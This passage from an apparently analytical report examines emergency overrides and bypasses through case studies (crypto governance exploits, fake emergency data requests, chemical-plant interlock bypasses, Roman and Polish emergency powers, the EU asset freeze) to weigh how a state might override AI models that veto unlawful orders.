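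On paper, this override is much stricter than the invented state's, which needs only one official. But Beanstalk gave votes to anyone who had deposited assets with it, and a new deposit carried votes immediately. On 17 April 2022 an attacker used a flash loan, which the borrower repays within the same transaction, to briefly get enough votes to pass two proposals that sent the project's funds elsewhere. Beanstalk Farms' *Beanstalk Governance Exploit* (2022) put the theft at about $77 million of users' assets. Halborn counts $181 million in losses, of which the attacker kept $76 million.

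A two-thirds threshold protects a system only if the votes belong to different people with different interests. In the formula, *q* looked tiny because so many voters would have had to agree, but one person could briefly hold all the votes required. A state could make the same mistake by giving the override to an emergency committee of nine whose members the president can replace on the morning of the vote.

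The one-day waiting period failed too. A delay helps only if somebody reads the proposals and has the power to stop a bad one. Beanstalk Farms, the development team, had that power but used it only after the theft, when it shut off the voting system and paused the whole project. This second override worked, but too late to save the money.

### Drift: two approvals and no wait

Drift, a trading platform on the Solana blockchain, gave administrative control to a five-member Security Council. On 1 April 2026 attackers took over the council's powers and drained about $280 million. Bloomberg's *A $280 Million Crypto Hack Exposes a Human Weak Link in DeFi* (2026) ranked it among the largest cryptocurrency thefts in history. *Latest crypto hack sees thieves make off with 280 million* (Garcia, 2026) reported that industry experts suspected North Korea.

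Two of the five members could approve any action on the council's behalf. The security firm QuillAudits found no flaw in the platform's own programs and blamed the council's setup and the deception of its members. Another firm, BlockSec, concluded from public records that the attackers had misled two members into approving instructions that handed over control. BlockSec wrote before Drift had published a full account, so details may change.

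A council of five that needs only two approvals can be easier to capture than a single official, because an attacker can try five people and needs to deceive only two. If the attacker has an independent 10% chance of deceiving each member, the chance of deceiving at least two is 8.1%, barely better than the 10% for a single official. Above about 13% per member, the council becomes the easier target, and at 20% the attacker succeeds 26% of the time. Four Pillars' *Reflections on the Drift Protocol Exploit* blames the exploit on the low threshold and the lack of any further safeguard, and compares Drift with Resolv, a project that was exploited ten days earlier and had never required more than one approval.

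There was also no delay. By QuillAudits' reading of the public ledger, the transfer of control was executed one second after it was proposed, so the other three members could not have objected even if they had been watching. Administrative control also covered the platform's own protections, and BlockSec reports that the attackers loosened the withdrawal limits before taking the money. An override that lets its holder switch off other safeguards is far more useful to an attacker than one limited to a single order. Larger councils and compulsory waiting periods are the obvious fixes, though a waiting period is hard to reconcile with the need to act quickly in an emergency.

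Drift's council held these powers permanently and could use them without declaring an emergency. It is therefore a better comparison for an override that has no trigger, or one whose trigger the holder can declare met at will, than for a tightly drafted one.

### Fake emergency data requests

Police who want information about a user from a phone or internet company normally need a warrant or another legal order. When a life is at risk, they can instead send an emergency data request, and the company may hand over the information without waiting for a court. The FBI's *Easy Access to Information for Conducting Fraudulent Emergency Data Requests* (2024) defines such a request as one that bypasses additional review of its legitimacy. In this report's terms, it is an override of judicial approval, triggered by a claimed threat to life.

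Criminals send companies fake emergency data requests, usually from hacked government or police email accounts. The FBI describes criminals offering government email addresses from more than 25 countries and charging $100 to teach the method. In one set of fakes from December 2023, the sender wrote that somebody would suffer greatly or die unless the company answered at once. According to the FBI, criminals use this urgency to cut short the analysis that might expose them. The claimed emergency gives the employee a reason to skip the usual check and also discourages them from verifying that the emergency is real.

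The number of possible senders makes this worse. Route Fifty's *Compromised Email Behind Fake Emergency Data Requests* (2022) reported that about 18,000 police organisations in the United States can make such requests, too many for a company to know them all. If each had a one-in-10,000 chance of having a hacked account at any given time, independently of the rest, there would be an 83% chance that at least one did. One hacked account is enough for criminals to target most companies, because those companies serve users everywhere.

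The method keeps working long after companies learned of it:

- In 2021 and 2022, hackers linked to the Lapsus$ group obtained user information from Apple, Meta and Discord, according to Martin (2026), in *Revolut handed customer data to fraudsters using government email account*.
- In 2025 the US internet provider Charter gave out a gamer's name, home address and phone numbers within minutes of receiving a forged email from a supposed Florida police officer. TechSpot, drawing on an investigation by Wired, reports that the sender belonged to a group that sells people's private details.
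- In September 2026 the British financial company Revolut confirmed that it had disclosed customer data to fraudsters. The requests came from a genuine government email account. Martin reports that the exposed data included passport copies, bank statements and transaction histories, and that many of the people targeted were wealthy and worked in cryptocurrency. Revolut said only a limited number of customers were affected.

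The false request Revolut received came from a real official address, which shows that such an address is weak evidence that a request is genuine. The FBI advises companies with doubts to contact both the sender and the authority the sender claims to represent. A reply to the hacked account would reach the criminal, so the useful check is to call the authority on a number the company already has.

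Checking can stop fake requests. PayPal refused one in March 2024 even though it cited a child-trafficking investigation and included a case number and a legal code. One seller of fake requests, quoted by Krebs on Security (2024), warned customers that some would fail and promised refunds. Dataminr's *Cyber Intel Brief* describes an advertisement that the security company found in February 2026, offering US police email accounts, forged identity documents and access to Kodex, a service that companies use to vet requests. The seller may not have had what they offered, but the advertisement suggests that criminals have started to target verification services too.

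False emergency requests are easy to hide among the many genuine ones. According to the SIRIUS Project's *Factsheet on the Status of Electronic Evidence* (2025), authorities in the European Union sent eight large internet companies 2,657 emergency requests in 2018 and 28,608 in 2024, or about 78 a day. Ordinary requests grew much more slowly, so the emergency share of all requests rose from 3% to 9%. There is no reason to think that most of this growth is abuse. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former chief security officer, told Bloomberg that police use emergency requests in real life-threatening cases every day (quoted in Malwarebytes' *Hackers fool major tech companies into handing over data*, 2022). But an employee who handles dozens of genuine emergency requests has good reason to assume the next one is genuine too.

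Schneier has long argued that once police can bypass encryption, criminals will use the bypass too. In *Criminals Exploiting FBI Emergency Data Requests*, he says he thinks the same holds for bypasses that involve no technology. The record on data requests supports him, but it is weaker evidence that every override will be exploited this way, because few overrides have thousands of authorised users whom the recipient has never met. An override of a concurrence rule might have one holder and a handful of people who receive the instruction. Impersonating the holder should be harder there, and the more relevant danger is probably that someone deceives the real holder with a false emergency.

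### Emergency powers that stopped a theft

Emergency powers have also saved a lot of money. Elem and Talmon collected 705 incidents from 2016 to 2026 in which blockchain projects lost money. They judged that emergency action could have applied in 601 of them and found that somebody took it in 130. In the 52 cases they studied in detail, emergency action protected about $1.6 billion, several times the combined losses of Beanstalk and Drift.

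Councils and committees had an average containment score of 54.4%, compared with 38.0% for small groups of people who held the keys. But councils and committees took 60 to 90 minutes to act, while the key-holders took about 30. There were only nine council cases, so the difference in scores may not mean much.

The most telling case is Balancer, a trading platform that attackers hit in November 2025. Its designers had given each pool of funds an emergency pause that would expire after a fixed period. In one group of pools that period had ended, so nobody could intervene and the attack succeeded. In a newer group the pause still worked, and the team used it to contain the loss. The two groups ran different versions of the program, so this isn't a clean experiment, but it is still good evidence that having no override can be expensive.

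Radiant Capital's emergency council intervened in October 2024 after attackers had compromised the devices of people who could approve transactions. According to Elem and Talmon, the theft began at 15:46 and the council had halted it on every affected network by 17:40, after a loss of about $50 million. Later that evening the project removed the compromised approvers. At Radiant, attackers gained control of one group's approvals and a separate emergency body limited the damage, the reverse of what happened at Drift.

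Other interventions came after the thief had the money. When attackers stole $220 million from Cetus, an exchange on the Sui network, in May 2025, the network's operators froze $162 million of it. They moved the frozen money only after a vote in which 90.9% of the voting stake was in favour. In April 2026 the Security Council of Arbitrum, another network, froze about $71 million of the $292 million stolen from Kelp DAO, according to The Block's *Arbitrum freezes $71 million worth of ETH stolen in Kelp DAO exploit* (2026). The council acted with information from law enforcement about the thief's identity, according to The Defiant's *Arbitrum Freezes 30,766 ETH Linked to KelpDAO Exploit*.

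Most of these powers can only stop things. Elem and Talmon observe that emergency overrides on blockchains typically give up liveness for safety, since they prevent bad transactions but also halt good ones. An override of a concurrence rule gives up safety for liveness, because it lets forces act when the models have not approved. The success of emergency pauses is therefore a good argument for letting somebody halt automated forces quickly, but a much weaker one for letting somebody launch them.

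Even a power to stop can be abused. MakerDAO, a lending project now called Sky, once had an emergency procedure for shutting down the whole system. It has since retired the procedure, which Elem and Talmon attribute partly to the risk that somebody would trigger it maliciously. Similarly, someone plotting against a state may need only the power to freeze the units guarding its parliament.

Arbitrum's council did more than pause. Arbitrum's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026) explains that the council temporarily changed the network's program so that it could move the funds out of the thief's account without the thief's consent. Most people who replied approved, but several were uneasy. Robby Greenfield pointed out that the council had shown it could act in the name of any address using the same part of the system, and that nothing limited this ability to recovering stolen money. Another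 noted that Arbitrum had published no criteria for using it. A third thought the episode showed the value of narrow emergency powers. That seems too generous, since the council's power was close to unlimited even though the council used it narrowly.

Arbitrum's council needs nine of its twelve members to agree. If an attacker had a one in ten chance of deceiving each member, independently, the chance of capturing the council would be about one in six million, compared with one in twelve for Drift's. So a broad emergency power isn't necessarily an easy target. The worry with Arbitrum is that nine members might choose to misuse the power together.

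Some holders also give up their power. After the Balancer attack, a seven-party emergency group at the StakeWise project recovered $20.7 million, and the team then started a vote to renounce the powers it had just used.

### How a state differs from these cases

In all three captures, an outsider exploited or deceived a system whose legitimate holders were honest. In an executive coup, the attacker is the legitimate holder, so verifying that a message came from the president doesn't help. These cases also can't show how often presidents abuse the powers they legitimately hold. The history of constitutional emergency powers is better evidence on that.

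The cases also give no usable value for *q*. People remember Beanstalk and Drift because they failed, and nobody has counted the similar councils that attackers tried and failed to capture. Elem and Talmon's collection doesn't supply that count, because it starts from incidents in which something went wrong and leaves out projects that had none. Blockchain projects are also open to anonymous attackers anywhere in the world. A state can guard its override holder, use secure lines and require people to meet in person, which might make *q* much lower. But attackers could gain control of a country, and they may include foreign intelligence services with years to prepare.

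A coup also takes longer than a second. South Korean lawmakers had hours to vote down martial law. Automated forces would probably leave lawmakers less time, so a state that relied on them would be closer to Drift's position than a state with an ordinary army would.

Money is also easier to restore than a government. Within two days of the attack, Beanstalk's developers were planning a relaunch, and Arbitrum's council could freeze the Kelp DAO funds because the thief didn't control the council. Plotters who have captured a state's automated forces may also control the courts, the legislature and the police, and there may be nobody outside their control who can reverse the order.

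## Safety interlocks that were bypassed before industrial accidents

In the thefts from Beanstalk and Drift, an outsider attacked the override. An override can also fail without an attacker, when people doing their ordinary jobs use it for something its designers never intended. Interlocks at chemical plants often have a bypass for emergencies or maintenance. A US federal agency investigates serious accidents at these plants and publishes its findings, so there is a detailed record of such failures.

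### The air hose at Illiopolis

The Formosa Plastics plant at Illiopolis, Illinois, made PVC from vinyl chloride, a highly flammable gas. Each batch reacted under heat and pressure in a closed reactor. Workers then emptied the reactor through a valve in the bottom, washed it out and drained the wash water through the same valve. Opening that valve during a batch could fill the building with vinyl chloride, so an interlock held it shut whenever the pressure inside the reactor exceeded 10 pounds per square inch (psi).

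Borden Chemical, which sold the plant to Formosa in 2002, had added a bypass to the interlock, which kept a reactor's bottom valve shut when the pressure was above 10 psi. If cooling, venting and a chemical inhibitor all failed to control a reaction, operators were to open the bottom valve and connect the reactor to an empty one. This would lower the pressure before a relief device vented vinyl chloride into the open air, a release that the company would have had to report. The pressure in such an emergency would be above the interlock's limit, so Borden put quick-release fittings on the air lines that worked the valve. An operator could disconnect the controls, plug in an emergency air hose and force the valve open. A supervisor had to authorise this but didn't have to watch.

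The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Vinyl Chloride Monomer Explosion* (2007) reconstructs the night of 23 April 2004. An operator cleaning reactor D306 was ready to drain it. He seems to have walked by mistake to D310, which stood in the same position in another group of four reactors and was in the middle of a batch, at a pressure of about 70 psi. The drain valve wouldn't open. Investigators later found its normal air lines disconnected and the emergency hose attached. They concluded that he probably thought D310 held only washing water and had a faulty valve.

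About 15,000 pounds of vinyl chloride poured out. The operator hadn't asked for permission or told anyone, so his colleagues probably assumed some equipment had failed. They stayed for up to five minutes, trying to lower the pressure, until the cloud exploded. Five people died, including the operator, and three more suffered serious injuries.

Anyone could use the hose to bypass the interlock, because nothing in the equipment checked that there was an emergency or that a supervisor had agreed. The only barrier was a written rule. Borden's own hazard review had recommended in 1992 that a supervisor be present whenever anyone defeated an interlock, and that this bypass require a supervisor's key, but neither change was made.

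Following the rule also took much longer than breaking it. Under Borden, each area had a group leader who knew when a bypass was justified and could usually get permission for one. Formosa abolished those posts on the day it took over and left a single shift supervisor in charge of the whole plant. The valve controls were on the lower floor, where operators couldn't see whether a reactor was running and didn't normally carry radios. The operator would have had to climb the stairs to ask why the valve wouldn't open.

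Using the hose also left no record and sent no signal. An operator who skipped the permission step could therefore expect nobody to notice, and on the night of the explosion everyone else looked for a malfunction because they had no sign that the hose had been used.

The plant had already had a clear warning in February 2004, when an operator used the bypass hose without permission on another reactor in mid-batch and vinyl chloride escaped through a vent. Formosa retrained its operators and set a deadline of 1 April to redesign the bypass, but staff met several times and couldn't agree on a design. The old hoses were still in place when the explosion happened 22 days after the deadline. Removing them in the meantime would have prevented another misuse, but it would also have taken away the emergency procedure, which may be why nobody did it.

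The interlock seems to have made managers at Illiopolis less worried. In 2003 an operator at Formosa's Baton Rouge plant emptied the wrong reactor and released about 8,000 pounds of vinyl chloride. The Illiopolis managers heard about the release but took no action because Baton Rouge had no interlock on that valve and their own plant did, even though anyone with a hose could defeat it.

### Two locks and one person

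Formosa's plant at Delaware City had two locks on each reactor's bottom valve. The operator who cleaned the reactors held one key and the control-room operator held the other. In May 2005 the control-room operator handed over the second key. The cleaning operator went to the wrong reactor, opened both locks and emptied a live batch, releasing about 2,500 pounds of vinyl chloride.

The handover followed company policy, which, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, told the control-room operator to give up the key in the control room so that somebody would always be there to watch the controls. As a result, only one person looked at the valve, even though it needed two keys. An override that needs codes from two officials has the same weakness if one reads their code to the other over the phone, because only the other then knows which order will be released.

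### A shortcut that managers knew about

Workers at Bayer CropScience's plant in Institute, West Virginia, had come to routinely bypass safety interlocks when starting the equipment. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Pesticide Chemical Runaway Reaction Pressure Vessel Explosion* (2011) traces this practice to a weak heater.

One vessel at the plant broke down leftover methomyl, an insecticide, in hot solvent. If the solvent is too cool, methomyl builds up instead of breaking down, and a large amount can react at once. An interlock blocked the feed until the solvent was hot enough. The target was 135°C, but operators said the heater could reach only about 130°C. Some of them switched off the interlock when the solvent was 5 to 10 degrees short and let in some methomyl, which in earlier start-ups had given off enough heat to make up the difference.

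On 28 August 2008 operators bypassed the interlock again, but this time nobody had filled the vessel with solvent first. Programmers had left a second interlock off, and faults elsewhere had made the incoming methomyl nearly twice as concentrated as usual. Someone had left the heater's steam valve shut, so the heater wasn't running. The methomyl was already reacting, which raised the temperature, and the operator at the controls took the rise as a sign that the heater was working. The vessel exploded and killed two workers. The county's emergency director advised more than 40,000 people to stay indoors.

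Before the 2008 explosion at Bayer CropScience, switching off the interlock was supposed to require a password, but supervisors often stayed logged in so that operators could turn off safety systems that caused trouble during start-up. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's press release *CSB Issues Report on 2008 Bayer CropScience Explosion* (2011) adds that managers knew about the earlier bypasses and that the plant was under pressure to resume production.

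The habit also hid the heater defect that had caused it. In 2005 a team reviewing the plant's hazards assumed that the interlocks were always on and apparently didn't know about the defect, so it never recommended a repair. After the explosion the Board told Bayer to examine, for every hazard, what would happen if somebody deliberately bypassed the safeguard. Bayer showed in March 2017 that it had done this at all its US plants, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Recommendations Status Change Summary* (2017).

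A government with an informal way to bypass its AI models could end up in Bayer's position. If officials routinely override one model's mistaken refusals and nobody records the overrides, the people responsible for that model won't learn that it needs fixing.

### An interlock that nobody switched back on

In May 2018, operators at Kuraray's plastics plant in Pasadena, Texas, were starting up a reactor and found that liquid wouldn't drain from it. Somebody had left a valve closed. While the operators looked for the cause, they disabled an interlock that would have cooled the reactor if the pressure rose too high. They then continued the start-up with the interlock still off.

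On 19 May the pressure passed the interlock's limit at about 9 a.m., but the automatic cooling didn't start. At 10:28 the emergency relief system opened and released ethylene into an area where contractors were working. The gas caught fire, and 23 people were injured.

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Ethylene Release and Fire at Kuraray America, Inc. EVAL Plant* (2022) puts most of the blame on the relief pipe, which pointed towards workers instead of upwards, so the disabled interlock was one of several causes. Disabling it probably mattered, though, because the pressure had fallen when an operator triggered the same cooling by hand earlier that morning.

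Kuraray had a procedure for bypassing interlocks, but the operators didn't use it. In the three and a half hours before the release, the control system sent two operators 552 alarms, or about 80 an hour each. Nobody seems to have decided to run the reactor without its interlock, but a bypass with no automatic end lasts until somebody remembers to remove it, and these operators were overloaded.

### How often people bypass safeguards

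Four accidents can't show how common bypassing is. Some of the best figures come from Germany, where the statutory accident insurers have twice surveyed workplace safety specialists about machine guards. For *Bypassing of protective devices on machinery* (2006), Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues questioned about 1,000 specialists and examined about 200 machines. According to DGUV, the insurers' umbrella organisation, the specialists estimated that people had tampered with the guards on at least 37% of stationary industrial machines, either permanently or for particular jobs.

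DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards* reports a second survey, of 839 people, from 2020 to 2022. Respondents estimated that guards were defeated on 27.2% of machines, with 10% defeated permanently and 17.2% restored after certain tasks. There may have been no improvement since the first survey, although the overall share was lower and 57% of respondents believed that tampering had become rarer over the previous decade. The first survey covered only metalworking firms, while the second covered all sectors, as DGUV points out elsewhere. In wood and metal firms, the closest match, the newer estimate was 39.6%.

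Workers tampered most with the safeguards that hindered their work. About 45% of respondents said that people frequently or permanently defeated movable guards, such as doors that stop the machine when opened. Only 15% said the same of devices like light barriers, which hinder work less. Workers most often defeated safeguards when finding and clearing faults.

Half the respondents said that a superior had known about a case of tampering. Where managers tolerated tampering, respondents estimated that 33% of machines were affected, compared with 22.9% elsewhere. In those workplaces, 36.8% of respondents reported an accident caused by tampering, compared with 17.9% elsewhere. Tolerance may not explain the whole gap, since firms with badly designed machines could have both more tolerant managers and more accidents. All these figures are estimates from specialists recruited partly at trade fairs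 and through social media.

Researchers have counted overrides in medicine. When a doctor orders a drug electronically, software can warn of a dangerous interaction with another drug, and the doctor can override the warning. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined 24,849 such alerts from 2009 to 2011 at primary-care practices linked to two Harvard teaching hospitals. Clinicians accepted only 40%, even though the practices had already screened the alerts to minimize unimportant ones. Reviewers checked 496 overrides by the 62 clinicians who overrode most often and judged 68.2% appropriate. The rest included some that exposed patients to sharp falls in blood pressure. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020) write in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* that numerous studies have found frequent overriding.

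Many medication alerts are reasonable to override. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support* reviewed 382 alerts about 20 drugs and found that only 7.3% were clinically relevant. The study selected drugs whose alerts doctors often overrode, so the clinically relevant share of all alerts may well be higher.

### How an exception becomes a habit

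Suppose a share *r* of refusals are correct, checking a refusal properly takes time and effort *D*, and overriding a correct one does harm *H*. Checking is worthwhile only if *r* × *H* is greater than *D*, so *H* must be more than 1/*r* times *D*. If 7.3% of alerts matter, *H* must be more than about 14 times *D*.

A concurrence rule could easily do worse than those alerts. If the earlier unanimity rule produces 96 false vetoes for every unlawful order that the models rightly refuse, only one refusal in 97 is correct. Checking refusals is still worthwhile, because the harm of a coup is easily more than 97 times the burden of checking. But officials will judge partly by experience, and after ten refusals an official has a 90% chance of never having seen a correct one. Under the four-of-five rule, one refusal in five is correct, and that chance falls to about 11%.

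Lost time also encourages people to bypass interlocks. Someone who waits for permission feels the delay immediately, while an accident is unlikely on any one occasion and may hurt somebody else. At Bayer the shortcut got the vessel started, and each success made the shortcut look safer than it was. Hofmann (2022), in *Playing Dangerously with Fire*, argues that most tampering starts with a safeguard that doesn't suit the work and comes to feel like harassment. DGUV's *Manipulation von Schutzeinrichtungen* (2021) adds that most people who work at a machine with defeated guards know the guards are defeated, but few feel at greater risk.

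People can also mistake a correct refusal for a fault. The operator at Illiopolis probably thought his valve was broken, but the interlock was working as intended. At Bayer, alarms kept stopping the centrifuges that separated methomyl crystals from liquid, because too much liquid was building up in them. It built up because methomyl had failed to crystallise, the same problem that later helped destroy the vessel. Operators blamed the new control system, which did have a fault of its own, and used a supervisor's open login to bypass the cut-off. An official who has seen dozens of false vetoes could make the same mistake when the AI systems correctly refuse an unlawful order.

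A high override rate isn't proof of this kind of habituation, because a count of overrides doesn't show whether people still examine each case. A doctor who overrides a useless alert is doing the right thing, and most of the overrides in the Harvard sample were appropriate.

### What process-safety rules require

IEC 61511 is the international standard for automated safety systems in process plants. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's Bayer report, the American version, ANSI/ISA 84.00.01-2004, recommends a safety system separate from the ordinary controls and requires key locks or passwords on bypass switches. Passwords achieve little if the people who have them leave logins open to save trouble, as happened at Bayer.

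The Center for Chemical Process Safety, an industry body that publishes engineering guidance, goes further. Its advice, which the Board cites in its Formosa and Kuraray reports, includes:

- written criteria for when anyone may disable a safety system, with approval from people of suitable technical and managerial rank;
- a check that the method of bypassing is appropriate, and monitoring of the process for as long as the bypass lasts;
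- a time limit;
- a record of the bypass, notice to everyone it affects, and a display of all the safety systems that are currently off;
- a work permit that ensures somebody restores the safeguard.

A display listing disabled systems might have reminded Kuraray's operators that their interlock was off. After the Illiopolis explosion, Formosa's three other PVC plants began to require a written permit signed by a manager to bypass an interlock, alternative safeguards while it was off, and a new review every 24 hours. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board thought a policy like this, combined with physical control of the air hoses, would probably have prevented the deaths.

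Engineers can also use layer of protection analysis, which gives credit only to safeguards that work independently of each other and whose effectiveness they can measure and audit. The Board concluded that the Illiopolis interlock would probably have received no credit, because its bypass was easy to use, poorly controlled and untraceable. The rule about asking a supervisor wouldn't have counted either, since a procedure works only if people follow it. By that standard, the invented state's five models would receive no credit, however accurate they are, because one official can override them and the law requires no record of it.

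Another approach is to remove the reason for the bypass. *Testing and Improving an ISO 14119-Inspired Tool to Prevent Bypassing Safeguards* suggests special operating modes for jobs that a guard would otherwise obstruct. The machine might run at a quarter of its full speed, and only while the worker holds down a control. The worker can then see the fault inside the machine without exposing anyone to it at full speed.

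Controls can also be too tight. The Kuraray reactor had an emergency valve that could have sent the excess ethylene to a flare to burn safely. To open it, an operator had to fill in a form, get a supervisor's approval and break a plastic fastener on a locked cap. Neither the procedures nor the training explained when to use the valve. By the time the relief system opened, the pressure alarms had been sounding for more than an hour and a half, and nobody had asked to use the valve. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board recommended removing the restrictions, and Kuraray has since made the valve open automatically.

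This is consistent with the advice on interlocks, because opening the emergency valve made the reactor safer, whereas disabling the interlock removed a protection. Halting automated forces differs from launching them in the same way.

### Missing cases and deliberate misuse

Accident reports are a biased sample of interlock bypasses. There is no accident to investigate when an operator forces a valve open in time to stop a runaway reaction, or bypasses an interlock a hundred times without harm.

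The German figures allow a rough estimate of how much tampering raises risk, because they include machines where nothing went wrong. According to DGUV, experts attribute about a quarter of machine accidents to tampering. If they are right, tampering adds about 33 accidents for every 100 that would have happened anyway. Those 33 occur on the 27.2% of machines with defeated guards, which would otherwise have had about 27 accidents, assuming that all the machines are otherwise equally dangerous. Tampering therefore raises a machine's accident rate to about 2.2 times what it would have been. That is a serious increase, but both inputs are expert estimates, and the result doesn't mean that a bypass usually ends in disaster. Only about half the respondents in the newer survey knew of an accident or near miss that tampering had caused.

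Intention is a bigger difference. The operator at Illiopolis would surely have stopped if a gauge beside the valve had shown him 70 psi. Labels, displays and training might similarly help an honest official who has misunderstood the situation, but they offer little protection against a plotter who knows exactly what an order will do. A key that somebody else holds could guard against both mistakes and plots, provided that person doesn't hand it over on request.

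Unrecorded use, an open login and colleagues who no longer noticed a bypass led to disaster even though the operators had every reason to avoid an explosion. Someone plotting to cause harm could look for the same weaknesses and wait for a good moment to use them.

The rates at which people bypass safeguards are harder to apply to the use of force. Doctors and machine operators deal with safeguards constantly, while a state might deploy armed forces at home only a few times a year, too rarely for anyone to form a habit of bypassing the rule. If the models had to approve every drone movement, officials would be in a position much closer to that of doctors. A state could therefore make this habit less likely by applying the rule only to dangerous orders, although a plotter could then prepare using orders that the models don't review.

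An interlock also usually responds to something people can measure. Anyone with the right gauge could have confirmed that the pressure in D310 was above 10 psi. A model's refusal rests on a judgement about law and facts that an official may sincerely dispute, and there may be no measurement that would settle the dispute. Officials may therefore decide that a refusal is mistaken more readily than plant operators decide that about an interlock, and they may have more trouble finding out if they were wrong.

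## Emergency powers as a way around vetoes and a route to seizing power

When an official and a model disagree about whether an order is lawful, no measurement can settle the dispute. Political bodies have faced the same problem for centuries. Some gave individual members a veto and also created a way around it for emergencies. Their history shows that the lawful holder of an override can abuse it, a danger absent from the cryptocurrency thefts and factory accidents.

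### The Roman dictatorship

The Roman Republic elected two consuls each year to govern and command its armies, and each could block the other's acts. When a war or domestic crisis required a single commander, one consul could name a dictator, usually on the Senate's advice. The dictator outranked both consuls, and neither could veto his orders.

The Roman dictatorship had tight limits. A consul named a dictator for a particular task, such as fighting one war or holding one election, and the dictator had to resign when he finished it, or after six months at the latest. The consul normally chose another man, so the person who started the emergency usually didn't hold the powers it created.

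Romans appointed dictators dozens of times before 202 BC, and historians know of none in that period who used the office to take lasting power. Much of the early evidence comes from writers such as Livy, who lived centuries later and liked stories about modest heroes. The story of Cincinnatus, who supposedly left his farm in 458 BC, beat an enemy army and resigned on the sixteenth day, may be partly legend. The evidence for the third century BC is better and fits the same pattern. Many of those dictators had routine tasks, such as running an election while both consuls were away with their armies.

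The limits probably held because a dictator had nobody to help him break them. His soldiers were citizens who expected to go home after the campaign. By the first century BC, soldiers served for years and depended on their general for land and money. Sulla captured Rome with such an army in 82 BC, and a new law made him dictator with no time limit. He published lists of enemies whom anyone could kill, rewrote the constitution and resigned within three years. Caesar took Rome in 49 BC and held the dictatorship for 11 days, then for a year, and then was given a ten-year term. In early 44 BC he became dictator for life, and senators killed him weeks later.

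Sulla and Caesar clearly abused the dictatorship, but neither got his army from it. They had already taken Rome, and the office made their control look lawful. In the invented state, the override gives its holder the use of the forces, so the holder wouldn't need to win over an army first. Automated forces also have no reason to go home, unlike soldiers with farms to tend.

Rome had stopped using the limited dictatorship more than a century before Sulla. From 121 BC the Senate responded to domestic crises with a decree urging the consuls to see that the state came to no harm. The decree named no task and set no end date. The consul Lucius Opimius relied on the first such decree to kill the reformer Gaius Gracchus and, by ancient accounts, some 3,000 of his supporters. A court later acquitted him. A state that gives up a strict override may therefore end up with a looser one.

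### The Polish veto and the confederated Sejm

In the Polish-Lithuanian Commonwealth, a single deputy could object and end a session of the Sejm, its parliament, cancelling everything the session had already passed. Historians usually date the first session lost this way to 1652. Under Augustus III, who reigned from 1733 to 1763, only one Sejm passed any laws. Foreign governments could stop a reform by bribing just one deputy, as a saboteur could block an order by corrupting just one model if all the models must agree.

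Nobles could get around the veto by forming a confederation, a league with a stated purpose. A Sejm that met as a confederation decided by majority, so no single deputy could block its decisions.

Foreign powers and Polish reformers both used confederations to get around the veto. In 1772 Russia, Prussia and Austria agreed to take nearly a third of the country and demanded that the Sejm ratify the loss. The Sejm of 1773 met as a confederation so that one objection couldn't block the treaties. Russian troops were in the capital, many deputies had taken bribes, and the majority gave in. The Sejm that opened in 1788 was also a confederation, and in 1791 it passed a new constitution while many opponents were still away after Easter. The constitution abolished both the veto and confederations, which the reformers no longer needed and had reason to fear. In 1792 its opponents formed a confederation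 anyway, with Russian backing, and Russia invaded.

A confederation lowered the number of votes required without giving the decision to one person. The invented state could do the same by requiring only three of its five models to agree in an emergency. If the models' mistakes are independent, this would let through under 1% of unlawful orders at the error rates used earlier, compared with the 10% risk from a single official. But majority rule did little to protect Poland once foreign troops could pressure all the deputies at once, and a flaw shared by the models would weaken the three-model rule in a similar way.

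### How the EU kept Russian assets frozen without unanimity

The European Union froze about €210 billion of the Russian central bank's assets in 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine. Most of the money was held in Belgium by the financial company Euroclear. The freeze was a foreign-policy sanction, so all 27 member states had to renew it every six months, and one refusal could have released the money.

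That gave each state a strong bargaining position. In January 2025 Hungary dropped its opposition to renewal after the European Commission declared that it would keep talking to Ukraine about gas supplies, according to Meduza's *E.U. extends sanctions and averts unfreezing Russian assets after Hungary drops opposition* (2025). When reporters asked Kaja Kallas, the EU's foreign policy chief, whether the declaration meant anything, she said it had meant something to Hungary.

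On 12 December 2025 the Council, where the member states' governments vote, found a way to avoid the next renewal. Article 122(1) of one of the EU's founding treaties allows a qualified majority, normally 15 of the 27 states with 65% of the EU's population, to adopt "measures appropriate to the economic situation". The Council of the EU's *Council Regulation (EU) 2025/2600* (2025) used this article to prohibit any transfer of the assets. The Council argued that Russia would spend the money on the war and on sabotage inside the EU, and that both would seriously damage European economies. The official result of the vote, in the Council of the EU's *Regulament al Consiliului privind măsurile de urgență pentru abordarea dificultăților economice grave* (2025), lists only Hungary and Slovakia as opposed.

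The Council acted on a veto it expected, before there was any deadlock. In a statement attached to the result, Hungary pointed out that the existing freeze ran until 31 January 2026 and that EU leaders were due to meet within a week. Waiting for an actual veto would have been risky, since the money could have left as soon as the sanction lapsed. But a trigger that covers predicted deadlock is much easier to meet than one that requires a failed vote.

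The change also means that the freeze continues until the Council ends it, whereas the earlier sanction expired unless every state renewed it. The Council must end the freeze once Russia has stopped the war, paid Ukraine enough for reconstruction and ceased to pose a serious risk to European economies. Ending it requires a Commission proposal and a qualified majority. Four states with more than 35% of the EU's population could therefore keep the freeze in place even if the other 23 wanted to end it, and the Commission could do the same by not making a proposal.

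The regulation calls its measures temporary but contains no end date. The Commission must review them every year, starting by 31 December 2026, but a review doesn't end the freeze by itself. Hungary objected that the Council had acted for an indefinite period. In a reply below Verfassungsblog's *From Security to Economics* (2025), one of the article's two authors notes that earlier measures adopted under Article 122(1) in response to the war all had time limits.

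They object mainly to the choice of article. The new ban is worded almost the same as the existing sanction, so they doubt that one could be foreign policy and the other economic policy. They conclude that the Commission proposed the regulation to get around the unanimity requirement, something the treaties forbid. One reader disputed this, saying that the EU's top court has sometimes allowed foreign-policy aims under other articles.

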